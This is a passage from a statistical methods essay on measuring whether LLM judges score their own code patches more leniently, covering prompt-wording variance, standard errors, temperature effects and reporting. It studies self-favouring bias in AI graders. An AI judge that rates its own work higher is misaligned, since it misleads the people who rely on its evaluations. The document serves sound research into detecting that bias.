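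Writing the sentences before seeing scores prevents a more serious error. Suppose the judge has no bias, and the effects of equally reasonable baselines follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The strictest of three baselines will be about 0.25 points below their average, and the strictest of ten about 0.46. An experimenter who tries ten and keeps the one with the clearest result will therefore report a bias of almost half a point that the judge doesn't have. Messing applies the same calculation to leaderboards on which developers test many versions of a model and publish the best score. He also cites a study of LLM-annotated data in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of significant effects.

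### Why more items don't remove the problem

A wording is like an interviewer in a survey. Sending one stern interviewer to ten times as many households gives a more precise measure of how people answer that interviewer, but the sternness still affects every answer. Learning how people answer interviewers in general requires more interviewers.

The same applies to the patches. Each score is the sum of an average for its condition, an effect of the wording, and a remainder that depends on the patch and the run. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the wording effects, σ the standard deviation of the remainder, K the number of wordings in each condition, and N the number of patches judged under each wording. If every wording gets its own patches, the standard error of the difference between conditions is

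√(2s²/K + 2σ²/(NK))

More patches shrink only the second term. Even with infinitely many, the standard error can't fall below

s × √(2/K)

With *s* = 0.3, σ = 2, and 600 patches under one wording in each condition, the standard error is 0.44. An analysis that ignores wording drops the first term and gets 0.12. A difference of 0.6 would then seem to be more than five standard errors from zero, when it is about 1.4. With 6,000 patches, the analysis that ignores wording gives 0.04, but the true standard error is still 0.43.

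Messing found this problem in real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Three LLM judges scored 4,676 of these contests under five prompts each. He took the average over all judges and prompts as the target and checked how often a 95% confidence interval from a single judge and prompt contained it. Coverage was reasonable with 100 contests but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval became narrower around that one combination's average. (Part of the error came from the choice of judge, so 78% isn't a measure of wording alone.)

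Treating wordings as a random sample is appropriate when the claim is general, such as "this judge favours its own patches". A developer who will only ever use one prompt can treat the wording as fixed and drop the formula's first term, but the result then describes only that prompt. The sample of wordings isn't truly random, because somebody wrote them, probably in a single style, so estimates of *s* are likely to be too low.

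### How many wordings are enough

The table applies the formula to a true effect of 0.6 points and *s* = 0.3, supposing the experimenter happens to measure both values exactly. Both are invented, and there are enough patches that only wording matters.

| Self-label wordings | Baseline wordings | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error | Degrees of freedom | Ratio needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
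| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 0 | No test possible |
| 1 | 3 | 0.35 | 1.7 | 2 | 4.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 4 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 | 4.5 | 18 | 2.10 |

The degrees of freedom measure how much information the experiment provides about *s*. Each condition contributes one fewer than its number of wordings, so with one wording per condition, the data contain no information about *s*, and the experimenter can't tell a wording effect from an attribution effect.

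Khullar and colleagues' rotation uses three baselines and one self-label wording, which is only slightly better. The single self-label wording contributes 0.3 to the standard error, and adding more baselines wouldn't reduce that.

Three wordings in each condition are still too few, even though the effect is twice as large as the spread between wordings. With only four degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 1.28, which includes zero. Four wordings in each condition would be just enough if the measured values matched the true ones, but they will vary, so the experimenter needs about six for an 80% chance of a significant result.

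An experimenter can test six wordings with the same number of calls as one. With 1,200 calls, one wording and 600 patches in each condition gives a standard error of 0.44, while six wordings with 100 patches each gives 0.21. Repeats are a less efficient use of calls once the experimenter knows the noise floor. On a safety benchmark, Messing estimated that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Most of the first gain probably comes from the extra judges.

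Matched sentences help more. In pairs such as "You wrote this patch" and "Another model wrote this patch", much of the wording effect cancels. With K pairs, the standard error is the standard deviation of the within-pair differences divided by √K. If the effects of matched sentences have a correlation of 0.75, that standard deviation is 0.3 × √(2 × 0.25) = 0.21, and three pairs give a standard error of 0.12. The ratio of the effect to its standard error is 4.9, which exceeds the 4.30 needed with two degrees of freedom. So three matched pairs can detect an effect that three unrelated wordings in each condition would miss, provided that the wording effects within pairs are strongly correlated.

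This also gives a way to check Chae and colleagues' label effect of 0.43 points. They used one matched pair, "your own selection" and "another language model", so the standard error from wording is the standard deviation between such pairs. The effect is at least two standard errors from zero only if that standard deviation is below about 0.2 points, and one pair isn't enough to estimate it. The effect was positive for all ten judges, but they all read the same two phrases, so a wording quirk that affects every judge would produce the same agreement. The follow-up on research proposals also used anonymous phrases of the same kind for self and other. A label effect is still the most likely explanation, and a few more pairs could easily test it.

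### Estimating the spread between wordings

The experimenter has to estimate *s* from scores that also contain noise, which makes wordings look more different than they are. Feng and colleagues derive the size of this error for verdicts. Their measure of spread uses squared distances between the verdict shares under different prompts, so it isn't on the same scale as *s*. With K prompts, two answer orders, and R calls for each combination, noise adds on average

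(K − 1)/(2KR) × the chance that two identical calls disagree

The temperature experiment used 48 prompts and four calls for each combination. At temperature 1, Qwen's apparent spread was .055, of which about .043 was noise. At temperature 0, the apparent spread was again .055, but less than .001 of it was noise. The wording effect therefore grew from about .012 to about .054 as the temperature fell, even though the uncorrected spread stayed the same.

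Their simplest model puts numbers on how a lower temperature exaggerates a judge's slight lean. The probability of choosing answer A is

1 / (1 + e^(−a/T))

where T is the temperature and *a* is the strength of the lean, positive for one wording and negative for the other. With a lean of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the judge picks A 62% of the time under one wording and 38% under the other. At a temperature of 0.1, the figures are 99% and 1%. Experimenters who judge at temperature zero may therefore need more wordings than those who sample at a higher temperature.

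An estimate of *s* from another study is also a poor substitute. In Messing's safety data, wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. Judges responded differently to the same rewording, and these differences mostly cancelled out in the average over judges. An experimenter who reads only the smaller figure might wrongly conclude that one prompt is enough for a study of a single judge.

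### Crossing, margins and reporting

To cross wording with author, an experimenter applies every pair of labels to both the judge's own patches and other models' patches. Each pair then gives two gaps between the self-label and the other-label, one for each kind of patch. Studies that imply authorship through layout can do the same with several wordings of the request.

The experimenter should also set a margin before seeing the results. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if its entire 95% interval lies above 5 percentage points, and they report how the number of biases changes with thresholds of 2 and 10 points. This avoids counting tiny but statistically significant effects as biases. But an effect that fails this rule doesn't show that the judge is unbiased. Showing that requires an equivalence test.

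Suppose the margin for the patches is 0.2 points. Ten wordings in each condition give an interval from 0.32 to 0.88, so the effect counts as a bias under this rule. If an equivalence test instead put the effect between −0.1 and 0.15, it would count as minor. The interval from three wordings, −0.08 to 1.28, supports neither conclusion, and the experimenter should say so.

The final report should print every prompt in full, including any that the experimenter later considers flawed, and give the average score under each. Readers can then calculate *s* themselves. *The Coin Flip Judge?* does part of this by printing both of its prompts and listing the flip rate and majority verdict for each question. A file with the score for each patch under each wording would also let others repeat the analysis with the patches paired.

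### Reading the results

The gaps in the next table are invented. Each row has four gaps, one for each matched pair of labels, except where the table compares two baselines.

| Pattern | Gaps on the judge's own patches | Gaps on other models' patches | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect survives all wordings and authors | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | The judge responds to the statement of authorship, whether or not it is true |
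| The effect appears only for the judge's own text | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 | A general wording effect is ruled out; the judge may recognise its own work |
| The effect follows one phrase | 0.9, 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | Phrasing artifact |
| The effect changes sign with the baseline | +0.2 against "another model", −0.2 against no label | The same | Both labels lower the score, and "another model" lowers it more |
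| The gaps have no stable sign | 1.1, −0.4, 0.8, −0.1 | 0.9, −0.5, 0.7, 0.1 | Wording matters more than authorship in this sample |

The average gap can hide these differences. When the effect appears with only one phrase, the average on the judge's own patches is 0.25, which looks like modest general leniency even though three of the four wordings show almost none. The experimenter can find the cause by changing one word of that phrase at a time, and should test the result on new patches because one wording in a large set will sometimes stand out by chance.

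The gaps with no stable sign average 0.35, with a standard error of 0.36. With only four pairs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.5. That range includes both no self-attribution bias and a very large one, so the next step is to write more wordings.

If an effect changes sign between baselines, as it did for Llama 4 Maverick in Chae and colleagues' experiment, and still does after the experimenter rewords both baselines, the change isn't an artifact, because comparisons with the two baselines measure different things. Comparison with the placebo shows whether authorship is involved at all. If "Here is a patch" lowers the score as much as "You wrote this patch" does, the presence of an extra sentence is enough to explain the drop.

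An effect that appears only for the judge's own patches could still come from a difference in the patches themselves. The experimenter should therefore match them with patches from other models that have similar test results, or similar blind scores from a separate run. If the gap remains after matching and across several prompt wordings, neither a single phrase nor a difference in quality explains it well.
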